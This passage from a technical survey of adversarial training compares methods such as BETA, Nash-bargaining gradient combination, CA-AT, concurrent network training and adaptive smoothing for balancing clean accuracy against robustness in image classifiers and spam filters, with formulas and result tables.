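The second row has the highest cross-entropy of any alteration within the budget, so even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would miss the adversarial example in the third row. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. An attacker can lower that probability by spreading the rest over several wrong labels without making any of them more probable than the correct one. With ten labels, a correctly classified picture can have a loss as high as 2.3, while a misclassified one can have a loss just over 0.69. This problem doesn't arise with only two labels, because cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin loss does.

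Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

The game is a bilevel problem, in which the outer choice depends on the solution of an inner problem. Solving the inner problem is provably equivalent to searching for an error. If the highest margin is positive, the alteration δ* that achieves it causes a misclassification. If the highest margin is negative, no alteration within the budget does.

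Keeping cross-entropy for the defender also avoids the difficulty with networks A and B. Cross-entropy never falls below zero, so one very safe picture can't make up for an error on another. With two labels, the average cross-entropy is 0.66 for A and 0.31 for B, so the defender picks B.

### BETA and its results

Robey and colleagues derive an algorithm called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each wrong label, it runs a separate gradient search for the alteration that raises that label's score furthest above the correct one's. It then keeps the alteration with the largest margin. BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) attacks each training picture in this way and updates the network with cross-entropy on the result. On CIFAR-10, BETA runs nine searches per picture where PGD runs one, so training takes considerably longer.

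BETA is an efficient way to test trained networks. On nine of the leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, 30 steps of BETA ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on average. AutoAttack found slightly more errors on every model, so the robust accuracies measured with BETA were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher. APGD-T, the attack within AutoAttack that also targets one wrong label at a time, found more errors than BETA on all but one model. BETA's advantage therefore seems to come from targeting labels in turn, not from anything specific to BETA.

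The training results cover robust overfitting as well as accuracy. In standard adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. Developers therefore usually keep the checkpoint that performs best on a separate validation set. The table compares the best and last checkpoints for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint.

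| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under ten-step PGD, best / last | Under APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.71% | 46.74% / 39.90% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 47.85% / 42.31% | 43.34% / 41.33% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 44.02% / 43.22% | 41.44% / 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.67% / 45.39% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.96% / 48.67% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

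BETA-AT loses little or no robust accuracy between its best and last versions. Robey and colleagues say that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting, and take this as evidence that the surrogate causes the overfitting. But the size of the overfitting depends on the attack used to measure it. Standard adversarial training loses almost seven points under PGD but less than two under APGD. Oddly, APGD finds fewer errors than PGD in the last version, although it should be the stronger attack.

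If the developer keeps the best version, the benefit is smaller. BETA-AT with ten steps has the same robust accuracy under APGD as standard adversarial training, and clean accuracy that is 1.7 points higher.

### Does the surrogate explain the conflict?

Robey and colleagues also attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the surrogate. They argue that years of training against weak attackers led to a plateau in robust accuracy, which encouraged the belief that robust and standard accuracy are irreconcilable.

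Their own results suggest that the surrogate explains at most a small part of the trade-off. The attacker in BETA-AT does not use the surrogate, yet going from five to 20 attack steps still lowers clean accuracy from 87.02% to 82.11% and raises robust accuracy under APGD from 41.44% to 45.27%. The 20-step network has higher expected accuracy than the five-step one only if attackers alter more than about 56% of inputs.

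The conflict between accuracy and robustness also appears where the surrogate loss cannot be the cause. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns classification errors directly, and it covers two labels, where maximising cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising the margin. BETA-AT recovers 1.7 points, while Bunzel measured an average gap of 7.6 points between robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 models. A better inner attack probably makes adversarial training somewhat more efficient, but it leaves most of the gap.

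### Spammers who must keep their message

In Robey and colleagues' game, both players care only about misclassified pictures, and their objectives differ because gradient methods can't optimize an error count. A spammer's goals actually differ from the defender's, since a message that gets past the filter is useless to the spammer if nobody can read it.

Benfield and colleagues build on the 2011 game. The learner trains a filter with weights w on n ordinary messages D and m messages X that the attacker controls. With the labels left out for brevity, the problem is

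$$\min_w\;\max_{X\in S(w)}\;\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(w,D_i)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(w,X_i)\Big]$$

where S(w) is the set of choices that are best for the attacker, according to the attacker's own loss. The model is pessimistic because, if several choices are equally good for the attacker, the learner expects the one that does the filter most harm. Clean performance enters through the first sum. The number of messages of each kind sets the trade-off weight, since the attacker's messages make up a share m/(n + m) of the total. If that share matches the share of real mail that attackers control, it is the attack share q.

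In the 2024 model, the attacker chooses how likely each word is to appear, and a program draws messages from those probabilities, so the attacker no longer edits individual messages. The model also drops the assumption that the attacker has a single best response, and Benfield and colleagues prove that there can be several. But the best responses in their proof all produce the same message, so they harm the filter equally. The pessimistic assumption matters only when tied best responses produce messages that the filter scores differently.

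An attacker with this much freedom may produce gibberish. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from real messages and requires each altered message to stay similar to its original. It uses BERT, Google's language model, to represent each message as a vector of numbers, and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

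One example is a spam email warning that the reader's account has been compromised. The attacker's loss is lower when the filter assigns the message a higher probability of being legitimate.

| Altered message | Similarity to the original | Attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same warning in other words | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| String of random letters | 0.735 | 0.443 |

Without a restriction, the attacker would send the random letters. A minimum similarity of 0.9 rules them out and leaves the reworded warning. The threshold works like a perturbation budget, except that a higher value allows only smaller changes. A developer could estimate the threshold from examples of messages before and after an attack, but such pairs are rare, so Benfield and colleagues expect most developers to find it by trial and error.

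In this email model, the attacker is milder only because the changes it can make are restricted. It wants to minimize the filter's estimate of the chance of spam, which also maximizes the filter's loss on a spam message. Within the allowed changes, the attacker therefore behaves just as a zero-sum opponent would, and tied solutions always harm the filter equally.

The 2024 paper reports more accurate predictions on later data than the 2011 model made, in tests on emails and on genuine and fake Amazon reviews. The 2025 paper reports that the restricted model performs even better on average than existing approaches.

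### How much clean accuracy a milder attacker saves

Ehrenberg and colleagues measured the saving in clean accuracy directly. They leave the perturbation budget alone and restrict which wrong labels the attacker gains from. A function u(y, y′) gives the attacker's gain when an input with correct label y receives label y′. The defender lists the gains that seem plausible in a set U and trains against the worst of them:

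$$\min_f\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,f(x+\delta_u))\big],\qquad \delta_u=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}u\big(y,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

If U contains every possible attacker, this is standard adversarial training. If U contains only an attacker who has nothing to gain from any attack, it is ordinary training. The size of U therefore acts as a trade-off weight, but the developer chooses it by asking what an attacker might want.

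They tried two broad sets on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. A semantic attacker gains only from errors within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat. An anti-semantic attacker gains only from errors across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. In each case, training against one attacker who gains from every label in question covers the whole set, so it costs no more than adversarial training. These are the accuracies for ResNet18:

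| Network trained against | Clean pictures | Semantic attacker | Anti-semantic attacker | Attacker who gains from any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic attacker | 78.9% | 52.5% | – | 40.7% |
| Anti-semantic attacker | 85.1% | – | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Any error | 79.8% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

A network trained to resist an anti-semantic attacker has 5.3 points higher clean accuracy than one given adversarial training, and it also does six points better against that attacker. Training against a semantic attacker doesn't improve clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial attacks already mostly make the network mistake a picture for a similar class, so ruling out dissimilar classes hardly makes the defender's task easier.

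The saving varies a good deal with the network and the data. With an anti-semantic attacker on CIFAR-10, it was 12.6 points for a VGG network and 12.2 for a vision transformer. On a 43-class road-sign dataset, it ranged from 1.1 to 7.7 points across the same three designs. The saving was larger where adversarial training had done more damage.

### When the attacker is worse than assumed

The last column of the ResNet18 table shows accuracy when the defender misjudges the attacker's goal. If the defender prepares for an anti-semantic attacker but the real one gains from any error, accuracy under attack is 33.4%, about 12 points lower than with adversarial training. The drop is larger for the vision transformer, from 33.3% to 13.1%.

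Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the share of inputs that attackers alter. If the guess is wrong and the attacker gains from any error, then with the ResNet18 figures the ordinary network has the highest expected accuracy when attackers alter fewer than about 19% of inputs, and the adversarially trained network does when they alter more than about 30%. Between those shares, the network trained for the guessed attacker is the best of the three. If the guess is right, the network trained for that attacker beats the adversarially trained one at every attack share, and beats the ordinary one once attackers alter about 10% of inputs.

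A narrower assumption about what the attacker wants can improve accuracy more, but it is also riskier if wrong. Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained against attackers who, for each class, benefit from only one wrong label. When they knew which labels these were, accuracy under attack was on average at least six points higher than with adversarial training, and up to ten points higher against the weakest of these attackers.

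To hedge against a wrong guess about the attacker, they replaced the expected attacker in some training batches with a randomly chosen attacker of the same single-label kind. Even with random attackers in 80% of the batches, the network did better against the expected attacker than an adversarially trained one. More random batches improved performance against the worst unexpected attacker, but even a network trained entirely on random attackers did less well against it than an adversarially trained one.

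The hedge worked better when the defender's guess about the attacker was roughly right. One network was trained against the single-label attacker that was easiest to resist, then tested against the worst of the attackers who gained only from errors across categories. When about 70% of the training batches were random, the network slightly outperformed adversarial training, even though the defender's guess had the wrong labels.

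## Bargaining between the clean and the robust objective

In a bargaining game between the two objectives, one player seeks a low loss on clean images and the other a low loss on attacked images. The players share one network, so they have to agree on every training step.

### Two gradients for one network

At each step, the training program computes the clean loss on a batch of images and the adversarial loss on attacked versions of the same images. The gradients of these losses with respect to the parameters are g_c and g_a, and their negatives, c = −g_c and r = −g_a, are the directions that lower each loss fastest. A small parameter change Δ lowers the clean loss by about c·Δ and the adversarial loss by about r·Δ.

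The gradients conflict if c·r is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90°. A small gradient descent step on either loss then raises the other. Training a separate network for each objective avoids this conflict because the two gradients then apply to different parameters.

Suppose a network has two parameters, with clean gradient c = (1, 0) and adversarial gradient r = (−1, 2). The gradients conflict because c·r = −1. Adding them with equal weights gives (0, 2), which lowers the adversarial loss but does not lower the clean loss. A different weighting would lower both losses here, but a weight set by hand before training, as in TRADES, can't adapt to gradients that change at every step.

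### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, also studied players who can make binding agreements. A bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements, each player's payoff from them, and a disagreement point, which is what the players get if they don't agree. In the early 1950s, Nash proved that only one solution meets four conditions:

- No other agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the other.
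- Swapping the players' names changes nothing.
- Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen changes nothing.
- Measuring a player's payoff on a different scale changes nothing.

The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, applied this to networks that learn several tasks at once. The possible agreements are all steps up to a fixed length, and the disagreement point is to leave the parameters where they are. For the clean and adversarial losses, their method, Nash-MTL, would choose

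$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\;(c\cdot\Delta)\,(r\cdot\Delta)\quad\text{with}\quad c\cdot\Delta>0,\;\; r\cdot\Delta>0$$

where ρ is the longest step allowed. Let ĉ and r̂ be the two improvement directions scaled to length 1. The product becomes

$$\|c\|\,\|r\|\,(\hat c\cdot\Delta)(\hat r\cdot\Delta)$$

The original lengths ‖c‖ and ‖r‖ only multiply the result, so they have no influence on which step is best. The best step uses the full length ρ and lies in the plane of ĉ and r̂, because any movement out of that plane uses up length without adding to either gain. Let φ be the angle between ĉ and r̂, and a the angle between ĉ and the step. For a step of length 1, the rest of the product is

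$$\cos a\,\cos(\varphi-a)=\tfrac12\big[\cos\varphi+\cos(2a-\varphi)\big]$$

This is largest when a = φ/2, so the best step bisects the angle between the two directions and points along ĉ + r̂.

In the example, r has length √5, so r̂ is about (−0.45, 0.89) and the sum is about (0.55, 0.89). The table compares this sum with other choices, all scaled to length 1.

| Step | Direction | Clean gain | Robust gain | Product |
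|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss only | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Adversarial loss only | (−0.45, 0.89) | −0.45 | 2.24 | −1 |
| Equal weights | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Nash bargaining | (0.53, 0.85) | 0.53 | 1.18 | 0.62 |

Under bargaining, each player gets 53% of the most it could gain from a step of this length. Weighting the clean loss at 69% and the adversarial loss at 31% would produce the same step, but the equivalent weights would be different at the next step.

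PCGrad (2020) removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, then adds the two remainders. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that when two gradients conflict, PCGrad improves both losses but favours the one with the longer gradient. Scaling the remainders to equal length before adding them removes this bias and, by symmetry, gives the bargaining direction. *Dual Cone Gradient Descent for Training Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) proves that for two losses, the Nash-MTL step has the same direction as one of the paper's own methods. So with two players, Nash's theory mostly justifies a simple rule that people also reach without it.

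Navon and colleagues did not test adversarial training. Their closest experiment has two tasks, labelling the objects in street scenes and estimating how far away they are. Nash-MTL performed 6.8% worse on average than a separate network for each task, while equal weights performed 22.6% worse. A method that sets weights from each task's uncertainty did slightly better than Nash-MTL, at 5.9% worse.

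### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, combine the clean and adversarial gradients directly, but without Nash's solution. They measure conflict by

$$\mu=\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

In the two-parameter example, μ is about 3.2. It is positive whenever the gradients point in different directions, even if a gradient step on either loss would also reduce the other. It also shrinks when either gradient shrinks, so a low μ can mean that one loss has stopped improving.

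They argue that conflict grows with the perturbation budget. For a small alteration δ, the adversarial gradient is roughly g_c + Hδ, where H describes how the clean gradient changes with the picture. Substituting this into μ gives

$$\mu=\tfrac12\Big[\|H\delta\|^2-\big(\|g_c\|-\|g_a\|\big)^2\Big]\le\tfrac12\|H\delta\|^2$$

The right-hand side grows with the square of δ, so doubling the budget quadruples the upper bound on μ. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and images with d colour values, the paper gives a bound proportional to d²ε², although its proof supports a tighter one proportional to dε².

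The upper limit on the conflict can rise without the conflict itself rising, so the experiments matter more here than the limit. Xue and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, so they could calculate the worst attack exactly. As they raised the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell.

Their method, CA-AT, has a setting γ, the cosine of the angle that the step should make with the clean improvement direction. If the two gradients are already closer together than that, CA-AT uses only the clean one. Otherwise the step is

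$$r+\lambda^*c,\qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\|r\|}{\|c\|}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\sin\varphi}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-\cos\varphi\right)$$

This adds just enough of c to turn r to the required angle, which is 37° when γ = 0.8. The step in the example is then (2.67, 2), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1, with a clean gain of 0.8 and a robust gain of 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the robust gain is −0.03. CA-AT therefore fixes the clean player's share in advance and leaves the robust player with whatever remains. Xue and colleagues intend this because they give clean accuracy priority, reversing the order in the two-stage rule that Gao and colleagues proposed.

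The motivating example for the method has two gradients of equal length that point in exactly opposite directions. Equal weighting gives a step of zero in this case, so training stalls. But the method's formula also gives zero, and no small step could improve both losses.

The next table compares CA-AT with training that gives each loss a fixed weight of one half. Both networks are ResNet18s, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

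| Attack | Fixed weight | CA-AT, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.39% | 86.59% |
| PGD | 47.03% | 74.42% |
| AutoPGD | 39.96% | 63.01% |
| Targeted FAB | 65.38% | 68.61% |
| AutoAttack | – | 35.17% |

CA-AT's 74.42% under PGD isn't believable as robust accuracy. It would put a small network above the RobustBench leader, which scores 73.71%. Quadrupling the perturbation budget to 32/255 lowers the PGD score by only four points, to 70.33%, when it should fall much further. Gradient masking is the likely explanation, and AutoAttack's 35.17% is a much better estimate of robust accuracy.

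Xue and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking by testing with Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients. CA-AT scored 73.44% and the fixed weight scored 68.08%. But an ordinarily trained network scored 70.30% in the same test, so the attack was too weak to show whether masking had occurred.

The CA-AT paper's tables give no AutoAttack score for the fixed-weight network, so the comparison here uses the ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training from the TRADES section, which had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack. CA-AT has higher expected accuracy than that network only if attackers alter fewer than about 24% of inputs, a rough figure because training details differ between the two papers. Raising γ to 0.9 increases clean accuracy to 90.09% but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.72%, so γ is another trade-off weight that someone has to choose.

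Results on other data are also mixed. Xue and colleagues report larger benefits when fine-tuning an already robust network to recognise bird species and dog breeds, and smaller ones on CIFAR-100, where their tests included AutoAttack.

Conflict can also come from outside the two classification losses. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2025) trace part of the lost accuracy to a gradient conflict in methods that train a network to represent an image and its altered version similarly.

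### A bargaining game among attacks

*Cooperation or Competition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, CVPR 2023) describes adversarial training as a bargaining game. The players are three attacks with budgets in different norms (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), rather than clean and robust accuracy, and the goal is to train one network to withstand all three.

An agreement in this game is a set of weights for the three attacks' gradients. The AVG method gives them equal weight. MAX trains only on whichever attack causes the highest loss, and MSD makes a similar choice at every step of the attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call it player domination when one attack has all the weight at every training step.

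One attack can provably dominate the others in a linear classifier trained on data like that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one robust feature and many weak ones. Under certain conditions on the attack budgets, the ℓ∞ attack always causes the highest loss, so MAX and MSD never use the other two attacks. If the ℓ∞ budget is also larger than the weak features' mean, the classifier's weights on those features change sign in every round, and training never converges.

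This is essentially the cycle that Balcan and colleagues found with a single attack, so domination alone can't be the cause. The cycle also requires the defender to respond fully to each attack before the next one arrives. According to a second theorem, domination makes every player's loss rise over time in a broader class of linear models. That is hard to reconcile with the standard result that gradient descent with small enough steps lowers a smooth convex loss.

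The proposed remedy, AdaptiveBudget, compares the lengths of the three attacks' gradients in each batch. The attack with the longest gradient gets a larger budget, the one with the shortest gets a smaller budget, and the third keeps the same budget. If the lengths are 3, 2 and 1, the program multiplies the budgets by 1.5, 1 and 0.5. This is meant to teach the network to handle the hardest attack, so that this attack stops dominating. AdaptiveBudget uses Nash's bargaining setting, but it doesn't maximise a product of gains as his solution does.

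These CIFAR-10 results are for the version that measures gradients in the ℓ2 norm. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under AutoAttack in all three norms.

| Method | Clean / robust, original | Clean / robust, AdaptiveBudget |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | 79.6% / 37.6% | 78.7% / 42.3% |
| MSD | 79.2% / 41.6% | 79.0% / 43.0% |
| AVG | 83.8% / 36.6% | 81.5% / 41.2% |

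AdaptiveBudget improves robustness in every row and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.3 points. AVG, where domination cannot occur, gains about as much as MAX, so avoiding domination probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

### Has anyone applied Nash's solution to the two losses?

No published work appears to apply Nash bargaining directly to the clean and adversarial losses, though one may exist. The experiment would be easy to run. With two players, the program only has to scale each gradient to length 1 and add them, though it must compute two gradients per step.

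Results on other tasks give reasons for caution. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) finds that Nash-MTL, as implemented, often fails to improve every task. The implementation only approximates Nash's solution, and using the exact two-player formula would avoid that approximation. A more basic objection is that most methods of this kind do no better than carefully chosen fixed weights, a result that *When Multi-Task Learning Meets Partial Supervision* (2023) attributes to Xin and others. A fair test would therefore compare bargaining with a range of β values in TRADES, under AutoAttack.

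### Equal standing is a value judgement

In Nash bargaining, the developer doesn't choose a trade-off weight because Nash's conditions already imply one. The size of a gradient doesn't affect the step, so multiplying the adversarial loss by 6 leaves the step unchanged. A developer who expects attacks on 1% of inputs therefore gets the same step as one who expects attacks on half of them. In the example, minimising the expected loss with attacks on 1% of inputs would give a step of (0.98, 0.02), almost entirely in the clean direction.

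Navon and colleagues call this scale invariance the only one of Nash's conditions that isn't natural for multi-task learning, but they defend it because the task with the largest gradient could otherwise dominate. The defence is convincing when one loss measures distances and another measures labelling errors, since they have no common unit. But the clean and adversarial losses are usually both cross-entropy on the same pictures, so the difference in their sizes carries information that bargaining discards.

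A developer can put the preference back. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses a generalised solution that Ehud Kalai published in 1977. With a weight p on the clean player, it maximises

$$p\,\log(c\cdot\Delta)+(1-p)\,\log(r\cdot\Delta)$$

At p = 0.9, the step in the example becomes (0.81, 0.58), with a clean gain of 0.81 and a robust gain of 0.34. Both gains stay positive for any p strictly between 0 and 1, which a weighted sum of losses doesn't guarantee, but someone again has to choose p.

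### Each bargain lasts one step

The bargain's predicted gains apply to a very small step, on one batch of pictures, against the current attack. The step changes the network and therefore the best attack on it. The optimiser may also change the step before applying it, a problem that *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) studies in networks that solve physics equations. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's update separately. If it quadrupled the first entry of (0.55, 0.89), the step would raise the adversarial loss.

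Navon and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and under some further conditions, Nash-MTL approaches a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. An adversarial loss may not be smooth, because the worst alteration can switch abruptly as the parameters change. Many networks are Pareto stationary, and some of them are poor compromises. For example, a network with the lowest possible clean loss has a clean gradient of zero, so it is Pareto stationary even if its robust accuracy is 0%. Bargaining from this network would stop at once, because every step that improved robustness would worsen clean performance.

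Developers could instead apply bargaining once, to finished networks, with the two accuracies as payoffs. The result would depend on the disagreement point, which is the payoff each player falls back on if they reach no agreement. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that a player with a better fallback has a stronger bargaining position. Among the six TRADES networks tabulated earlier, bargaining with a fallback of zero for both accuracies selects β = 4, with 82.90% clean and 50.25% robust accuracy. Raising the clean fallback to 80% changes the choice to β = 1, with 87.01% clean and 44.68% robust accuracy.

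## Combining an accurate network with a robust one

Each training step has to trade off the clean and robust objectives only because they share one network. Several designs use a separate network for each objective and combine the two, either by letting them influence each other during training or by mixing their outputs afterwards.

### Two networks that imitate each other

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, train a natural network F on clean pictures and a robust network G on attacked ones. Each network learns the correct labels and also learns to imitate the other's output. For a picture x with label y and an alteration δ, their losses are

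$$L_G=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(G(x+\delta),y\big)+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,G(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$L_F=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(F(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\text{KL}\big(G(x+\delta)\,\|\,F(x)\big)$$

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitation counts relative to the labels. It doesn't directly weigh clean against robust accuracy, because each network is trained for only one of them. In each training step, PGD searches for the δ that maximises the robust network's loss, and the optimiser then updates each network's parameters to lower that network's own loss. The developer deploys only G.

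The next table shows the effect of α for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under PGD-20.

| α | Natural network, clean | Robust network, clean | Robust network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.29% | 85.94% | 48.93% |
| 0.5 | 94.88% | 86.33% | 50.62% |
| 0.7 | 94.42% | 86.24% | 51.37% |
| 0.9 | 90.12% | 84.87% | 55.12% |
| 1.0 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0.00% |

When α is between 0.1 and 0.7, more imitation slightly improves both the clean and the robust accuracy of the robust network. Between 0.7 and 0.9, α acts like a trade-off weight, and the robust network gains 3.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy.

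The best-known result is for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with α = 0.5. The robust network reached 68.20% clean and 44.29% robust accuracy, compared with 65.70% and 42.36% for standard adversarial training. The attack was 100 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 2/255, half the RobustBench budget for ImageNet. Robey and colleagues showed that untargeted attacks, which aim at no particular wrong label, can miss adversarial examples when there are many labels, so both robust figures are probably too high.

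Arani and colleagues compared the method with TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet. Its robust accuracy was 1.4 points higher than that of TRADES under 20 steps of PGD, but 0.2 points lower under 1,000 steps. Its clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher.

### Are the two networks opponents?

Arani and colleagues say that the two networks train "in a minimax game". The attacker and the robust network, G, do play a zero-sum game, because the attacker maximises exactly the loss that G minimises. But the two networks don't oppose each other, because each one's cross-entropy depends only on its own parameters. They affect each other only through the divergences, which both are trained to minimise.

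Suppose both losses used the same symmetric measure of disagreement, D. For a given attack, either network could then lower its own loss only by lowering this total by the same amount:

$$(1-\alpha)\big[\text{CE}(G(x+\delta),y)+\text{CE}(F(x),y)\big]+\alpha D$$

Game theorists call this a potential game, in which both players are in effect minimising the same function. The match is only approximate because the Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric, but the two divergences reach zero at the same point and are nearly equal when the outputs are close.

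A hypothetical two-label example shows how much conflict remains. The natural network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on a clean picture, and the robust network gives it 60% under attack. The natural network could be made less confident, lowering its 95% to 80%.

| α | Losses of G and F at 95% | Losses of G and F at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 and 0.10 | 0.47 and 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 and 0.51 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

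With α = 0.9, the change raises both networks' payoffs. With α = 0.1, it would raise the robust network's payoff slightly but lower the natural network's, so the natural network stays at 95%. The two payoffs can therefore favor different choices of which network should adapt, but neither network's payoff rises because of the other's errors. The measurements match this pattern, with the natural network's clean accuracy falling five points as α rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

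At α = 1, neither loss includes the correct labels, so the networks only have to produce matching outputs. They can do this without classifying anything, which explains the 10% in the last row of the CIFAR-10 table.

### A natural network as a guide

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, use a similar design and write it openly as one joint minimisation:

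$$\min_{F,\,G}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|G(x+\delta)-F(x)\big\|^2+\beta\,\text{CE}\big(F(x),y\big)\Big]$$

Here F and G are the networks' raw scores, and β is 1. The robust network learns to give an attacked picture the same scores that the natural network gives the clean one, and the natural network adjusts to make this easier. The robust network never trains on the labels directly.

They also tried a fixed guide that was trained beforehand. On CIFAR-100, the fixed guide led to 67.72% clean accuracy and 30.20% robust accuracy under PGD-20, while the guide that kept learning led to 66.29% and 34.30%. The two guides had different designs, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a natural network can become easier to imitate if it keeps learning, with a small loss in clean accuracy.

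These are the results under AutoAttack for WideResNet-34-10. The guided version builds on TRADES but gives no weight to the TRADES divergence.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% / 52.64% | 56.50% / 26.87% |
| With a natural guide | 88.22% / 52.86% | 70.03% / 27.05% |

The 13.5-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, with no loss of robustness, is one of the largest achieved by changing only the training. The first row also confirms that the 56.61% originally reported for this TRADES network was about four points too high.

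Cui and colleagues tested whether accuracy and robustness need separate parameters. When the two networks shared their convolution weights and differed only in how they normalised their inputs, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 70.03% to 64.89% and robust accuracy fell from 27.05% to 24.02%.

### Mixing two finished networks

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, leave training alone and mix the outputs of two networks that already exist. If g is the ordinary network's probability for label i and h the robust network's, the mixture's score for that label is

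$$\log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)\big)$$

The combined classifier picks the label with the highest score. The weight α now directly sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and a developer can change it without retraining, just as they could change the probabilities of a random draw. The logarithm doesn't affect which label is picked, but it turns the probabilities back into raw scores, which avoids the double softmax that weakened the attacks on Bayesian networks.

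It is not obvious why this should work, since an attacker can make the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong label. Suppose the attacker does so. The ordinary network then adds 1 − α to the wrong label and nothing to the correct one. If the robust network still gives the correct label a probability that is higher by a margin m, the correct label wins as long as

$$\alpha\,m\;\ge\;1-\alpha,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m\;\ge\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

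Bai and colleagues prove that the mixture withstands every alteration within the budget for which the robust network keeps a large enough lead. At α = 0.5, the robust network would have to be completely certain. At 0.6 it needs a lead of 67 percentage points, and at 0.8 a lead of 25. The proof assumes nothing about the ordinary network, but it requires mixing probabilities rather than raw scores. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one very large wrong score could outweigh everything else.

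An invented example shows how the mixture can correct both networks. Both pictures show a cat, and α is 0.6.

| Picture | Ordinary network, cat / dog | Robust network, cat / dog | Mixture, cat / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0% / 100% | 80% / 10% | 48% / 46% |
| Clean | 98% / 2% | 35% / 50% | 60% / 31% |

The mixture labels both pictures correctly, although each network gets one wrong, because the robust network is more confident when it is right on an attacked picture than when it is wrong on a clean one. Bai and colleagues measured this pattern in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its leading label was ahead by an average of 77 points (median 93) on attacked pictures it labelled correctly, and by an average of 43 points on clean pictures it got wrong. The ordinary network's average lead was 98 points on clean pictures it labelled correctly.

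With a median of 93, an α of 0.52 would be enough to protect half of the attacked pictures that the robust network gets right. This estimate is slightly optimistic because Bai and colleagues measured the margins on alterations that PGD found, and other alterations within the budget could leave smaller margins. In their experiment, accuracy under PGD rose from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of the robust network's accuracy, when α was around 0.5.

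### A third network that sets the weight

A fixed α applies the same mix to every picture, so Bai and colleagues train a mixing network that uses intermediate results from both classifiers to set α for each picture. Ideally, α is low for clean pictures and high for attacked ones.

They prove that some rule for choosing α makes the combined classifier correct whenever either network is correct, under the same separation condition as in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. But the rule in the proof picks the ordinary network exactly when that network gives the correct label, so applying it requires already knowing that label. The proof therefore gives little reason to think training can find such a rule.

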